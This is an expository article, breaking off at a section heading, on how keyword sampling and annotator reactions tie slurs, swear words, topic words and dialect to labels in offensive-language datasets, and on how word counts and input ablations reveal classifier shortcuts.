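# Word cues in offensive-language datasets and the ablation tests that detect them

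## Offensive-language datasets and the problem of word cues

An offensive-language dataset is a collection of short texts, usually social media posts, that people have labeled as offensive or harmless, or with finer classes such as hate speech. Researchers use these datasets to train classifiers, programs that assign the same labels to new texts, and to measure how often the classifiers are right. In many of the datasets, certain words appear with certain labels so regularly that a classifier can score well just by spotting those words. A word cue is a word or short phrase whose presence predicts a label. The usual cues are swear words, insults for social groups, and the ordinary names of those groups.

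Platforms now leave a large part of moderation to software. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that TikTok marked as fully automated 91% of the moderation decisions it filed in the European Union's public database for the second half of 2025. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI did half of Meta's content review by June 2026, though Meta (2026) has said that people will keep a key role in the riskiest decisions. These reports do not show how often a platform's system misjudges a post because of a single word, but a classifier with that fault can now take down a post before any person has seen it.

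### From labelled posts to a score

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, built a dataset that later studies often reuse. They started from Hatebase, a list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech, and searched Twitter for people who had used those terms. They collected these users' 85.4 million tweets and randomly sampled about 25,000 that contained a listed term. This way of collecting texts itself creates word cues. They wrote a definition of hate speech and paid crowd workers to sort each tweet into one of three classes: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. At least three workers labelled each tweet, and the majority choice became its label, which left 24,802 labelled tweets.

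Their classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each feature of a text a numerical weight, adds the weights of the features present and turns the sum into a probability. The features included single words, sequences of two or three words, grammatical tags and counts of things such as hashtags. Training adjusts the weights so that the predicted labels match the annotators' labels as closely as possible. If a word appears mainly in tweets with one label, its weight for that label tends to rise, whatever the reason for the pattern.

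Researchers normally test a classifier by comparing its predictions with the annotators' labels on a held-out test set, which is a portion of the labelled texts not used in training. Davidson and colleagues held out a tenth of the tweets while they compared models, but they trained the final version on all the tweets and then used it to label those same tweets. If their published scores come from that last step, they overstate how well the classifier would label new tweets.

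When a classifier flags hateful posts, a false positive is a non-hateful post that it flags, and a false negative is a hateful post that it misses. Accuracy is the share of all posts that it labels correctly, which can mislead when one label is rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. A program that always answered "not hateful" would be right about 99.7% of the time but would never find a hateful tweet. The accuracy of always predicting the most common label is called the majority baseline, and a classifier's accuracy means little without that baseline for comparison.

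Two other measures ignore the easy negatives. Precision is the share of flagged posts that deserved the flag, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier caught. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, even if accuracy is high. Trujillo and colleagues list the figures that YouTube reported to the EU for its automated moderation of user content, which covers far more than hateful text. The reported accuracy was 0.989, but the precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.0015 give an F1 of about 0.003. An average over several classes can also hide a low score for one of them. Davidson and colleagues reported an overall F1 of 0.90, but for the hate speech class precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, which give an F1 of roughly 0.51. Only about one tweet in twenty belonged to that class.

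### Kinds of speech and kinds of word

Profanity is swearing, whether or not the speaker aims it at anyone ("This bloody printer has jammed again"). Offensive language is broader and vaguer, and its definitions rely on rude wording and on how the receiver feels ("That's a crap haircut"). Abuse involves an intention to hurt ("You're a pathetic loser and I hope they sack you"). Hate speech is abuse that attacks people for belonging to a group, and it needs no swearing ("Women are too stupid to vote"). Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, distinguish offence, abuse and hate speech in much the same way, using intention to separate abuse from offence.

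These boundaries differ between datasets. Tonneau and colleagues use "hate" and "offensive" as mutually exclusive labels, the first for insults to a protected group and the second for all other insults. Davidson and colleagues told their workers that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets for African languages, defines a neutral text as one that "does not contain any bad language", so a cheerful remark with a swear word in it cannot be neutral. Even trained annotators using the same definition disagree. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, agreement among the three annotators per tweet was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

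A slur is a word that insults people as members of a group. An identity term, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "women", names a group and is not in itself an insult, although hateful posts contain many such terms. Some words can be either, such as "queer", which some speakers use as an insult and others use to describe themselves.

### One word in four texts

Take the mild insult "freak" and a keyword rule that flags every text containing it, except where the text opens with "I'm a".

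| Text | Use of the word | Correct label | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody wants you on this team, freak." | Insult | Offensive | Offensive |
| "Happy birthday, you wonderful freak!" | Friendly remark | Harmless | Offensive (wrong) |
| "A man on the bus called my sister a freak." | Report of abuse | Harmless | Offensive (wrong) |
| "I'm a tidiness freak and I live in Leeds." | Self-description | Harmless | Harmless |

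The rule gets two of the four texts wrong, both false positives, and would get three wrong without its exception. It also misses a fifth text, "People like you should eat outside with the dogs." This is implicit abuse, meaning abuse that contains no slur or profanity, so the rule finds no listed word.

On these four texts the rule's accuracy is 50%, below the majority baseline of 75%. The same rule would score much higher on a collection of 200 posts if 100 of them contained "freak", and 90 of those but only 10 of the others were insults. Flagging every post with the word would then give 90% accuracy against a baseline of 50%, but the rule would be no better at telling a birthday greeting from an insult.

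Davidson and colleagues found both errors in their own classifier. It wrongly flagged a post in which a gay man praised the casting of an openly queer actor. It failed to flag a post that contained no slur but asserted that anyone in the United States who is not an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has no right to be alive.

How common such texts are depends on the dataset. Yin and Zubiaga searched three datasets for 1,532 Hatebase terms and 298 swear words and counted the matches under each label. One was Davidson and colleagues' collection. Another, known as Founta, holds nearly 100,000 crowd-labelled tweets, and in the third, AbuseEval, experts relabelled an older set of offensive posts for abuse. From the published counts one can work out how a bare keyword rule would do if the task were to separate offensive or abusive posts from normal ones:

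| Dataset | Majority baseline | Accuracy of keyword rule | F1 of keyword rule | Normal posts flagged | Offensive or abusive posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 67% | 73% | 0.44 | 583 | 3,169 |
| Founta | 68% | 89% | 0.83 | 5,517 | 5,687 |
| Davidson | 83% | 84% | 0.91 | 3,992 | 49 |

A rule that only checks posts for listed words beats the baseline by 21 points on Founta. On AbuseEval the same rule misses 2,163 of the 2,927 posts that the experts labelled as abuse, because those posts contain no listed word. Its 0.91 on the Davidson data is the least impressive figure in the table. Nearly every post there contains a listed term, so the rule flags almost all of them, and flagging every post would also score 0.91. Some of the normal posts it flags contain nothing rude, because Hatebase includes everyday words such as "bird" and "charlie".

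Trained models are subtler than a word list, but they make the same two errors. When Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT, a neural language model from 2018, on each dataset, it tended to label offensive posts without keywords as harmless and, less strongly, to flag normal posts with them. More recently, Tonneau and colleagues examined the 0.5% of tweets that the best available hate speech classifiers scored highest. On average, 38% of these tweets were profane or aggressive but attacked no protected group, and they were the main source of false positives. Other false positives quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. The same study tested GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model since overtaken by newer ones, which reached high recall only with very low precision. However, the error analysis covered the specialised classifiers, so it does not show that swear words caused GPT-5.1's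 errors.

### Three questions about a cue

Discussions of word cues often run three questions together, and evidence that settles one of them can leave the others open.

Counting is enough to show whether a word predicts the label in a dataset. The table above is based only on such counts, so it doesn't depend on any classifier.

A classifier can ignore a word that predicts the label if the rest of the text carries the same information. It can also respond to a word that predicts nothing in the dataset, because a model like BERT has already learned the offensive associations of slurs from the text it was first trained on. A good score on held-out texts doesn't show whether the classifier relies on word cues, because those texts normally come from the same collection and contain the same cues. A classifier that has learned only which words go with which label can look capable as long as those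 words still predict the label, much as the horse Clever Hans seemed to perform simple intellectual tasks but was responding to involuntary cues from its handler.

Ablation means removing or destroying part of something to see how performance changes, which can reveal what a model relies on. Engineers had long ablated parts of models. In The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, Benjamin Heinzerling (2019) urged researchers to ablate datasets as well, by withholding part of each input, shuffling it or assigning random labels. He was writing about an experiment by Niven and Kao on a reasoning test in which a model must pick which of two statements makes an argument valid. BERT chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It still scored 71% when Niven and Kao withheld the argument and showed it only the two statements, which should have made the task impossible.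 When they rebalanced the data so that words such as "not" no longer favoured one answer, its accuracy fell to chance.

Neither counts nor ablations can show whether a classifier is wrong to rely on particular words, because that depends on what the label is supposed to mean. A classifier that looks for swear words is applying the definition if "offensive" means "contains bad language", but it is relying on an artefact if "offensive" means an attack on a person. An artefact is a word cue or other surface pattern that predicts the label because of how people made the dataset, not because of what the label is supposed to mean. A shortcut is a rule, based on an artefact, that a trained model uses instead of the intended distinction. Identity terms are the clearest case of an artefact, since no sensible definition of abuse makes the word "gay" abusive. Slurs are a harder case, and researchers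 dispute whether a classifier that treats a slur as evidence of abuse is making a mistake.

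## How particular words become tied to labels

A word can become tied to a label when researchers choose which posts to collect or when annotators label them. Some of this association would appear in any sample, because people use slurs to abuse each other. The rest is an artefact of the choices that the researchers and annotators made.

### Searching with a list of words

Hateful posts are rare. At the average rate that Tonneau and colleagues measured, an annotator reading tweets at random would read about 345 for each hateful one. Most researchers therefore search for posts first and label them afterwards. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hateful or offensive text and found that 73 selected posts by keyword or hashtag. Only 26 took posts sent to particular pages or accounts, and 25 took posts written by particular users. These counts overlap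 because 47 datasets combined several methods.

The collection that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017 is a clear case of keyword sampling, since every tweet they sampled contained a Hatebase term. Yet *In Data We Trust* (Madukwe, Gao and Xue, 2020) reports that only 5.77% of the tweets were labelled hate speech, while 77.43% were labelled offensive and 16.80% neither. The workers who read a tweet unanimously called it hate speech in only 1.3% of cases. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the Hatebase list was imprecise and recommended a shorter one for anyone who has to use a list.

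So knowing which listed term a tweet contains helps much more in predicting whether this dataset labels it hate speech than knowing only that it contains one, which helps little. Davidson and colleagues reported that tweets with the n-word ending in "-er" or the long form of the homophobic f-slur were generally labelled hate speech. The n-word ending in "-a", the short form of the f-slur and "b-tch" occurred in both hate speech and merely offensive tweets. Workers tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive, so a classifier can partly separate the two classes by checking which kind of slur a tweet contains.

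Harmless words on the list, such as "charlie" and "bird", can also become cues. The tweets that the classifier most confidently placed in the "neither" class were in the dataset because they contained such words. When nearly all the other tweets in a dataset contain a swear word or a real slur, "bird" may well predict that a tweet is harmless.

A keyword search also misses abuse that contains none of the keywords. Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to avoid this in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) by not using a word list. They trained five kinds of classifier on each of five earlier datasets and used the resulting models to score a large random sample of tweets. They then randomly selected tweets that at least one model had scored above a threshold and sent them to annotators, who judged 14.1% of them hateful. That is well over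 twice the share in the Davidson data, although the two projects defined hate speech differently. Several existing detection models did far worse on the new tweets than on the older datasets. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their method could still miss a form of hate that is absent from all five earlier datasets, because the models that choose the tweets learned from those datasets.

### Topics, authors and targets

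Some collectors search for topics that attract abuse instead of searching for slurs. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined how this method, which they called biased sampling, affects a dataset. They contrasted it with boosted random sampling, in which collectors start with a random sample and then increase the share of abusive posts.

Their main example is a collection of about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Waseem and Hovy had searched Twitter for 17 terms likely to turn up abuse, and many of the tweets they found argued about whether women should be football commentators. Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in the collection by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

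PMI(word, abusive) = log [ P(word and abusive) / (P(word) × P(abusive)) ]

The top four words were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In the Founta dataset, which was built by boosted random sampling on the same platform, nearly all of the top ten were swear words, insults or slurs.

A made-up example shows how a neutral word can become tied to a label. Suppose that 1% of posts on a platform are abusive, and that the rate is the same for posts about football. A collector searches for a hashtag that people use to complain about female commentators. The search finds half of the abusive football posts but only one in 200 of the harmless ones, because most football talk has nothing to do with the hashtag. Abusive football posts are then 100 times as likely to enter the dataset as harmless ones, so about 50% of the football posts in it are abusive. If abusive posts on other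 subjects are only ten times as likely to enter as harmless ones, about 9% of the posts on those subjects in the dataset are abusive. "Football" therefore predicts abuse in the dataset, although it does not on the platform. This would not have happened if the collection method had raised the share of abuse equally across all subjects.

Wiegand and colleagues tested the consequences by training FastText, a simple and widely used text classifier, on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. They gave it 500 new, randomly chosen tweets that mentioned "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were. They also deleted 25 topic words they judged unrelated to abuse, then retrained and retested the classifier on the same collection. Its F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7 out of 100, although the deleted words made up about 0.2% of the vocabulary. Deleting the 17 search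 terms instead lowered it to 76.3. Some of those terms appeared mostly with one label, such as the hashtag "WomenAgainstFeminism" with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones.

Those falls probably understate the problem, since Wiegand and colleagues looked for topic words only among the 100 words most associated with abuse. Their comparison of six datasets is further evidence of it. Classifiers usually scored higher on datasets where a larger share of abusive posts contained a word from a list of abusive words. The Waseem and Hovy data was an exception, since only 44% of its abusive posts contained such a word, yet FastText scored 80.5 on it, against 71.8 on a dataset where the share was 51%. When the classifier was trained on Waseem and Hovy's data and tested on the other five datasets, its F1 was between 53 and 62. Models trained on Founta and on a large set of Wikipedia comments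 still scored about 85 on each other's data. The six datasets also differ in where their texts come from and what their makers counted as abuse, so sampling may not explain the whole gap.

In the same collection, one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two others wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier that learns one person's favourite phrases and subjects will do well on such data, even without the account names. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author and adding random posts that contain the words tied to a label. Random tweets about football, for example, are unlikely to be sexist, so adding them would weaken the link between "football" and the sexist label.

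Names of social groups become cues in much the same way, except that the name is actually part of the attack. People who attack a group usually name it. Members of the group and others also name it in ordinary conversation, but a collector looking for attacks picks up little of that. In a 2012 dataset by Warner and Hirschberg, which contains much antisemitic material, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. "Hollywood" and "CBS" were among the most predictive words there, because of the conspiracy theory that Jews control the American media. In a set of Facebook comments, even common Arabic first names predicted abuse. A classifier trained on such data can misclassify plain self-description, as Dixon and colleagues found in 2018 with "I am a gay man".

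### Annotators who react to a word

Even a representative sample would contain word cues if annotators labelled posts by their vocabulary. Some of Davidson and colleagues' annotators seem to have done so, despite their instructions. They labelled as hate speech a tweet that called curiosity a b-tch, and another that used the slur "redskins" to object to it, asking why nobody was boycotting the "racist" team name.

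Instructions and definitions vary a good deal between datasets. Yin and Zubiaga compared how annotators had labelled the n-word ending in "-a" when Black speakers used it among themselves. They found a friendly example labelled hateful in the Founta data, while workers on the Davidson data consistently labelled similar tweets offensive. The Founta workers had begun with very brief definitions, and the dataset's creators settled the final classes only after a first round of labelling.

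A majority vote removes the mistakes of a careless individual but not a reaction that most annotators share. Wang and colleagues found that 48 of their 135 datasets used a simple majority to settle disagreements, and that 78 gave no information about who the annotators were. Without that information, outsiders cannot easily judge whose reactions the labels record.

Dialect is the best-studied example of a shared reaction. African American English is a variety of English that many African Americans and some other people speak, and some words that outsiders find rude are ordinary in it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) estimated how likely each tweet in the Davidson and Founta data was to be in this dialect. They used an existing model that had learned which words are typical of tweets from areas with different racial make-ups. The estimate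 had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the Davidson data and 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the Founta data. Its correlation with the hate speech label was slightly negative in the Davidson data and 0.14 in the Founta data.

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural classifier on each dataset. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier trained on the Davidson data wrongly marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans. It made the opposite error more often on the white-aligned tweets, marking as harmless 7.9% of those that annotators had labelled hateful or offensive, compared with 1.1% for African American English. Its overall accuracy was nevertheless higher on African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. That can happen when annotators have labelled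 most tweets in a dialect offensive, because a classifier that marks nearly every tweet offensive will then match nearly all their labels.

A correlation cannot show whether annotators misread the dialect or the sampled tweets in that dialect really were ruder, so Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. They collected five judgements of each tweet in each of three conditions. One group of crowd workers saw only the tweet, a second also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat this as a sign of the author's race, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race directly. Workers said that African American English tweets could offend someone in 42.5% of answers without the extra information, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the prompt about race. They said that the tweets offended them personally in 26.9% of answers without the extra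 information and 18.0% with the prompt about race, while the smaller fall with the dialect alone was not statistically significant.

The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so a sizeable part of the "offensive" label depended on what workers assumed about the speaker. The experiment does not establish which answers were right. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. It also does not isolate the effect of single words, since a dialect differs in more than vocabulary.

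### From the word list to the dialect

Keyword sampling and annotators' reactions can reinforce each other. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, point out that Twitter users wrote some Hatebase terms far more often than others, and that several of these frequent terms are common in African American English. The keyword search therefore returned a disproportionate number of tweets in that dialect, and annotators labelled many of them offensive.

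They trained a logistic regression on the words and short phrases in each of five Twitter datasets. They then applied the five classifiers to tweets from users whose language, by the same kind of estimate that Sap and colleagues used, was typical of either Black or white Americans. There were 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets, from which they repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000. These are some of the average shares that the classifiers flagged:

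| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |

The fifth dataset, which feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled, also produced a classifier that flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned tweets. Using expert annotators evidently does not always prevent the problem. The one clear exception was the racism label in the Waseem and Hovy data, which the classifier trained on that data rarely assigned to tweets from either group.

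Part of the gap might come from a few words that one group uses more. The n-word ending in "-a" appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. To test this, Davidson and colleagues (2019) compared only tweets that contained the word. The classifier trained on the Davidson data labeled 57.8% of these black-aligned tweets hate speech and 41.8% offensive, compared with 64.5% and 34.7% of the white-aligned ones. It therefore flagged more than 99% of the tweets in both groups as one or the other. The word almost entirely determined whether a tweet was flagged, and the rest of the text affected only which label it got.

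Other differences remained after the check. Among tweets containing "b-tch", the classifier trained on Founta classified 7.4% of the black-aligned ones as hate speech but only 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. Other rude words may explain this, or the classifier may have learned to treat harmless features of the dialect as signs of abuse. Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the two samples may also have differed in how much abuse they contained.

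### Keyword-intensive and keyword-dependent datasets

Yin and Zubiaga distinguish keyword-intensive datasets, in which a large share of posts contain a slur or swear word, from keyword-dependent ones, in which the presence of such a word is closely associated with the label. A collection of rap lyrics could be highly keyword-intensive without being keyword-dependent if the harmless lyrics contained as much swearing as the hateful ones.

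The three datasets that Yin and Zubiaga compared were collected in different ways. Unlike Davidson and colleagues, Founta and colleagues began with a random sample, then added tweets that had a negative tone and a word from Hatebase or a list of swear words. AbuseEval reuses posts from an older dataset, whose creators had searched for less obviously rude phrases, such as "you are", "she is" and "gun control". To compare the labels, Yin and Zubiaga sorted all posts into abuse, offensive and normal. They counted hate speech as abuse, treated Founta's "abusive" class as offensive because its annotators could not tell abusive posts from offensive ones, and put spam with the normal posts.

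The shares of posts with at least one listed word, worked out from their counts, are as follows. The last column measures keyword-dependence.

| Dataset | Abuse | Offensive | Normal | All posts | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 26% | 41% | 6% | 15% | 0.36 |
| Founta | 54% | 87% | 8% | 32% | 0.76 |
| Davidson | 98% | 99.9% | 96% | 99% | 0.16 |

In all three datasets, abusive posts contain a listed word less often than merely offensive posts. Yin and Zubiaga conclude that searching for slurs and swear words brings in more offensive posts but lowers the proportion that are abusive. Abuse makes up 63% of the abusive and offensive posts in AbuseEval, 15% in Founta and 7% in Davidson. This order fits their explanation, but AbuseEval also defines abuse more broadly than the other two datasets, which would produce the same order.

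Yin and Zubiaga used the chi-squared statistic to test whether labels depend on keywords. For each combination of keyword presence and label, they subtracted the number of posts expected if the two were unrelated from the actual number, squared the difference and divided the result by the expected number. Chi-squared is the sum of these values. In the Davidson data, we would expect about 37 normal posts without a listed word, but there are 171. This combination contributes 486 of the total of 619.

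The totals are 1,831 for AbuseEval and 57,343 for Founta, but they aren't directly comparable. Doubling every count in a table doubles chi-squared without making the association any stronger, and Founta has seven times as many posts as AbuseEval. Cramér's V corrects for size. For a table with two rows, such as posts with and without a keyword, the formula is

V = √(chi-squared / n)

where n is the number of posts. V is 0 if keyword presence and label are unrelated and 1 if the association is as strong as it can be. By this measure, Founta's labels are about twice as keyword-dependent as AbuseEval's, not 31 times.

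Davidson's sampling would have produced a low value whatever instructions the workers received. Of its 24,783 posts, 24,563 contain a listed word, as do all but 22 of the 1,430 abusive posts. When nearly every post contains a listed word, the presence of one can do little to distinguish the labels. Even if all 220 posts without a listed word had been normal, V would have reached only 0.21. Yin and Zubiaga give some of the credit for the low value to the instructions, which told workers not to judge by words alone, and these may have helped.

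A low V also doesn't rule out that particular words predict the label, because the test counts "bird" and the worst racial slur as the same event. Davidson and colleagues' remarks about individual slurs suggest that some words do, and researchers have since measured, in bits, how much information 50 offensive words alone provide about these labels. Yin and Zubiaga's own breakdown shows that, in the Davidson data, slurs about sexual orientation are fairly common in hate speech but very rare in the other two classes, and slurs about gender seldom appear in normal posts. V can also miss cues that are not on the lists, so a dataset full of sexist tweets about football could score close to zero.

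### How a trained model errs with and without keywords

Yin and Zubiaga next fine-tuned BERT on each dataset, meaning they trained the ready-made model further on the labelled posts. They averaged the results of eight trained models and sorted the errors by whether a post contained a listed word.

When Yin and Zubiaga tested BERT on posts from the same dataset it was trained on, its tendency to label posts without a keyword harmless was about equally strong on all three datasets, despite their different values of V. They think two influences cancelled out, because the Davidson labels depend least on keywords but the dataset also has very few abusive or offensive posts without keywords to learn from. BERT detected abuse more easily when it contained a keyword, but often labelled it merely offensive. This mistake was most common on Davidson and least common on AbuseEval.

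The datasets differed more on normal posts with a keyword. BERT wrongly flagged these most often on Founta, where the labels depend most on keywords, somewhat less often on AbuseEval, and much less often on Davidson. The Davidson model recognised normal posts about equally well with and without keywords. Its training data contain thousands of normal posts with a listed word, so it has many chances to learn that such posts can be harmless. However, this advantage is partly due to words like "charlie", and does not mean that the model can distinguish a friendly slur from a hostile one. The Davidson model also sometimes flagged normal posts without a keyword, which the other two models seldom did.

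Testing on another dataset made most of these problems worse. The table gives macro-averaged F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for abuse, offensive language and normal posts, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

| Tested on | Trained on Davidson | Trained on Founta | Trained on AbuseEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.752 | 0.582 | 0.466 |
| Founta | 0.633 | 0.738 | 0.582 |
| AbuseEval | 0.477 | 0.544 | 0.634 |

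Every model did best on the dataset it was trained on. In a new dataset, normal posts without keywords were the easiest to classify, and abuse was hard to recognise even when it contained a slur. Offensive posts with keywords, which had been easy within a dataset, became noticeably harder. Rude words are strongly tied to the "offensive" label in every dataset, but the words or their uses seem to differ somewhat between datasets. Training on two datasets and testing on the third raised the score to 0.571 on AbuseEval and 0.640 on Founta, but not on Davidson, where it was 0.577.

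These scores do not separate the effect of word cues from that of differing definitions. A model trained to find hate speech will miss other kinds of abuse in AbuseEval however well it interprets the text, and with only three datasets Yin and Zubiaga could not vary one property while keeping the others fixed. The overall averages also do not show how the models did on posts without keywords. Models trained on Davidson and Founta scored better on each other's data than the AbuseEval model did, mainly because most of the abusive and offensive posts in both datasets contain a listed word. The AbuseEval model did better on posts without one, but the whole Davidson dataset has only 49 such abusive or offensive posts, too few to affect the score much.

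## Counting cue words, scrambling texts and shuffling labels

Cramér's V scores a whole word list at once, but *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) introduced a way to score single words. This study of BERT also led Heinzerling to propose dataset ablations. Other researchers later used both the word counts and the ablations to check a dataset of offensive language.

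### A cue in a choice between two answers

Each question in their argument test gives a claim, a reason for it and two statements, only one of which, called the warrant, connects the reason to the claim. In one question the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong answer is that they all do. Adding or removing a "not" is an easy way to reverse a warrant, so the word may well be more common in right answers than in wrong ones, or the reverse.

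Niven and Kao defined three measures for a word or word pair k. With n questions in the dataset, they are:

applicability(k) = number of questions in which exactly one of the two warrants contains k

productivity(k) = share of those questions in which the warrant containing k is the correct one

coverage(k) = applicability(k) / n

In an invented set of ten questions, each with two possible warrants, six questions have "not" in only one warrant, and that warrant is correct in four of the six. Of the other four questions, one has "not" in both warrants and three have it in neither. The applicability of "not" is 6, its productivity is 4/6, or 0.67, and its coverage is 6/10, or 0.6. Someone who picks the warrant with "not" when only one contains it, and tosses a coin for the other four questions, can expect 4 + 2 = 6 correct answers. With two possible answers, a cue is useful to a model if its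 productivity is above 0.5.

The strongest single-word cue in the real dataset was "not". The last column of this table, calculated from the other two, gives the accuracy expected from picking the warrant with "not" and otherwise guessing.

| Part of the dataset | Productivity | Coverage | Accuracy of the "not" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 60% |
| Validation | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55% |
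| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 52% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57% |

The rule is barely better than guessing on the test questions, so "not" alone cannot explain BERT's best score of 77%, only three points below the average for people without training. Niven and Kao found other cues, mostly common words such as "is", "do" and "are" and pairs such as "will not". They also found that BERT relied less on "not" than two simpler models did, at least on the questions that were easiest for it. It had apparently learned when to use something else instead. Counting words one at a time cannot measure how much a model gains from combining cues in this way.

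### Withholding part of the question

Partial inputs avoid this difficulty because the experimenter doesn't need to know what the cues are. Niven and Kao retrained BERT with parts of each question missing. They repeated the training many times from different random starting points, since results vary a lot on a dataset with only 1,210 training questions.

| What BERT received | Median accuracy | Best run |
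|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3% | 73.2% |

They explained the 77% by adding up the best runs. The warrants alone gave 71%, cues involving the reason added four points and cues involving the claim added two. This sum is not very reliable, because the two gains could overlap and the medians do not follow the same pattern. The comparison in the first two rows is more convincing. In a typical run, BERT's accuracy fell by less than four points when it was given only the warrants.

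The best evidence comes from the rebalanced test set. Niven and Kao gave each argument a second version with the opposite claim, such as "Google is a harmful monopoly", and kept the reason and the two warrants the same. The correct answer to the second version is the warrant that was wrong in the original, so any rule that uses only the warrants gets exactly one of the two questions right, whichever words it relies on. BERT, trained on the original questions, averaged 50.4% on this set, and its best run reached 53.3%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

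That verdict applies to BERT but not to later models. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on the balanced data, and it averaged about 82% accuracy. However, a RoBERTa model that scored 83.1% with the full question scored 78.5% without the reason. When they withheld the claim instead, accuracy was exactly 50%, as the balancing guarantees. They also repeated Niven and Kao's word counts and found no cue strong enough to explain the results.

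Branco and colleagues took the high score with the reason left out as a strong sign of shortcuts. They may be right, since Niven and Kao had already noticed that BERT could beat chance when trained on balanced data, and attributed this to patterns across claims and warrants. But a model can do well on a partial input because the missing part wasn't necessary. A person who reads only the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly might also guess that the right warrant is the one in which other search engines don't redirect to Google.

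Newer models do well on the original questions even with few or no solved examples from which to learn the dataset's cues. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested several general-purpose language models without further training. Llama 3.3 reached an F1 of 0.865 from instructions alone and 0.908 after four solved examples. Trained people get about 91% of the questions right. Four examples can hardly teach a model which words tend to mark the correct warrant, but the questions have been public since 2018, so Llama's original training data may have included some of them.

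Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, found the same pattern as Niven and Kao in a different dataset. In this test, a model reads a false statement, such as "He drinks apple", and picks the best of three explanations of why it makes no sense. Again "not" was the most productive word, with a productivity of 0.72 and a coverage of 0.47 in the training data. The larger of two RoBERTa models chose correctly 85.4% of the time when it saw only the three explanations, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 93.8% when it also saw the statement.

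An explanation of why something is impossible will often contain a negation, so "not" is not purely an artefact here. The model had also learned more than the cues. Kavumba and colleagues set aside the 449 test questions that a smaller RoBERTa model could not reliably answer from the explanations alone. With the statement included, the larger model still got 79.1% of these right, compared with 98.0% of the others.

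### Heinzerling's four ablations

When Heinzerling urged researchers in The Gradient to ablate their datasets, he proposed four changes and said what he would infer if the score hardly moved:

| Change | Inference if the score stays about the same |
|---|---|
| Withhold part of each input | The dataset contains cues that allow shortcuts |
| Shuffle the words or sentences | The model has not learned to use their order, and cues let it succeed without doing so |
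| Give a tenth of the examples, or all of them, random labels | The model probably learned nothing interesting about the task |
| Replace noun or verb phrases with random ones | The dataset may contain cues unrelated to content, such as sentence length |

He added that the second inference holds only if the task requires attention to order. He also suggested that every new dataset begin with a trial period, like the public test version of a computer program. During this period, researchers would report how well a model did on the dataset but make no claims about the task behind it. The period would end once ablations had made them reasonably sure that the dataset contained no simple cues.

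All four inferences start from a score that does not fall. Heinzerling did not say how far the score must fall to clear a dataset, or what a model relying only on cues would score on the altered data.

### A dataset that separates trolling from hate speech

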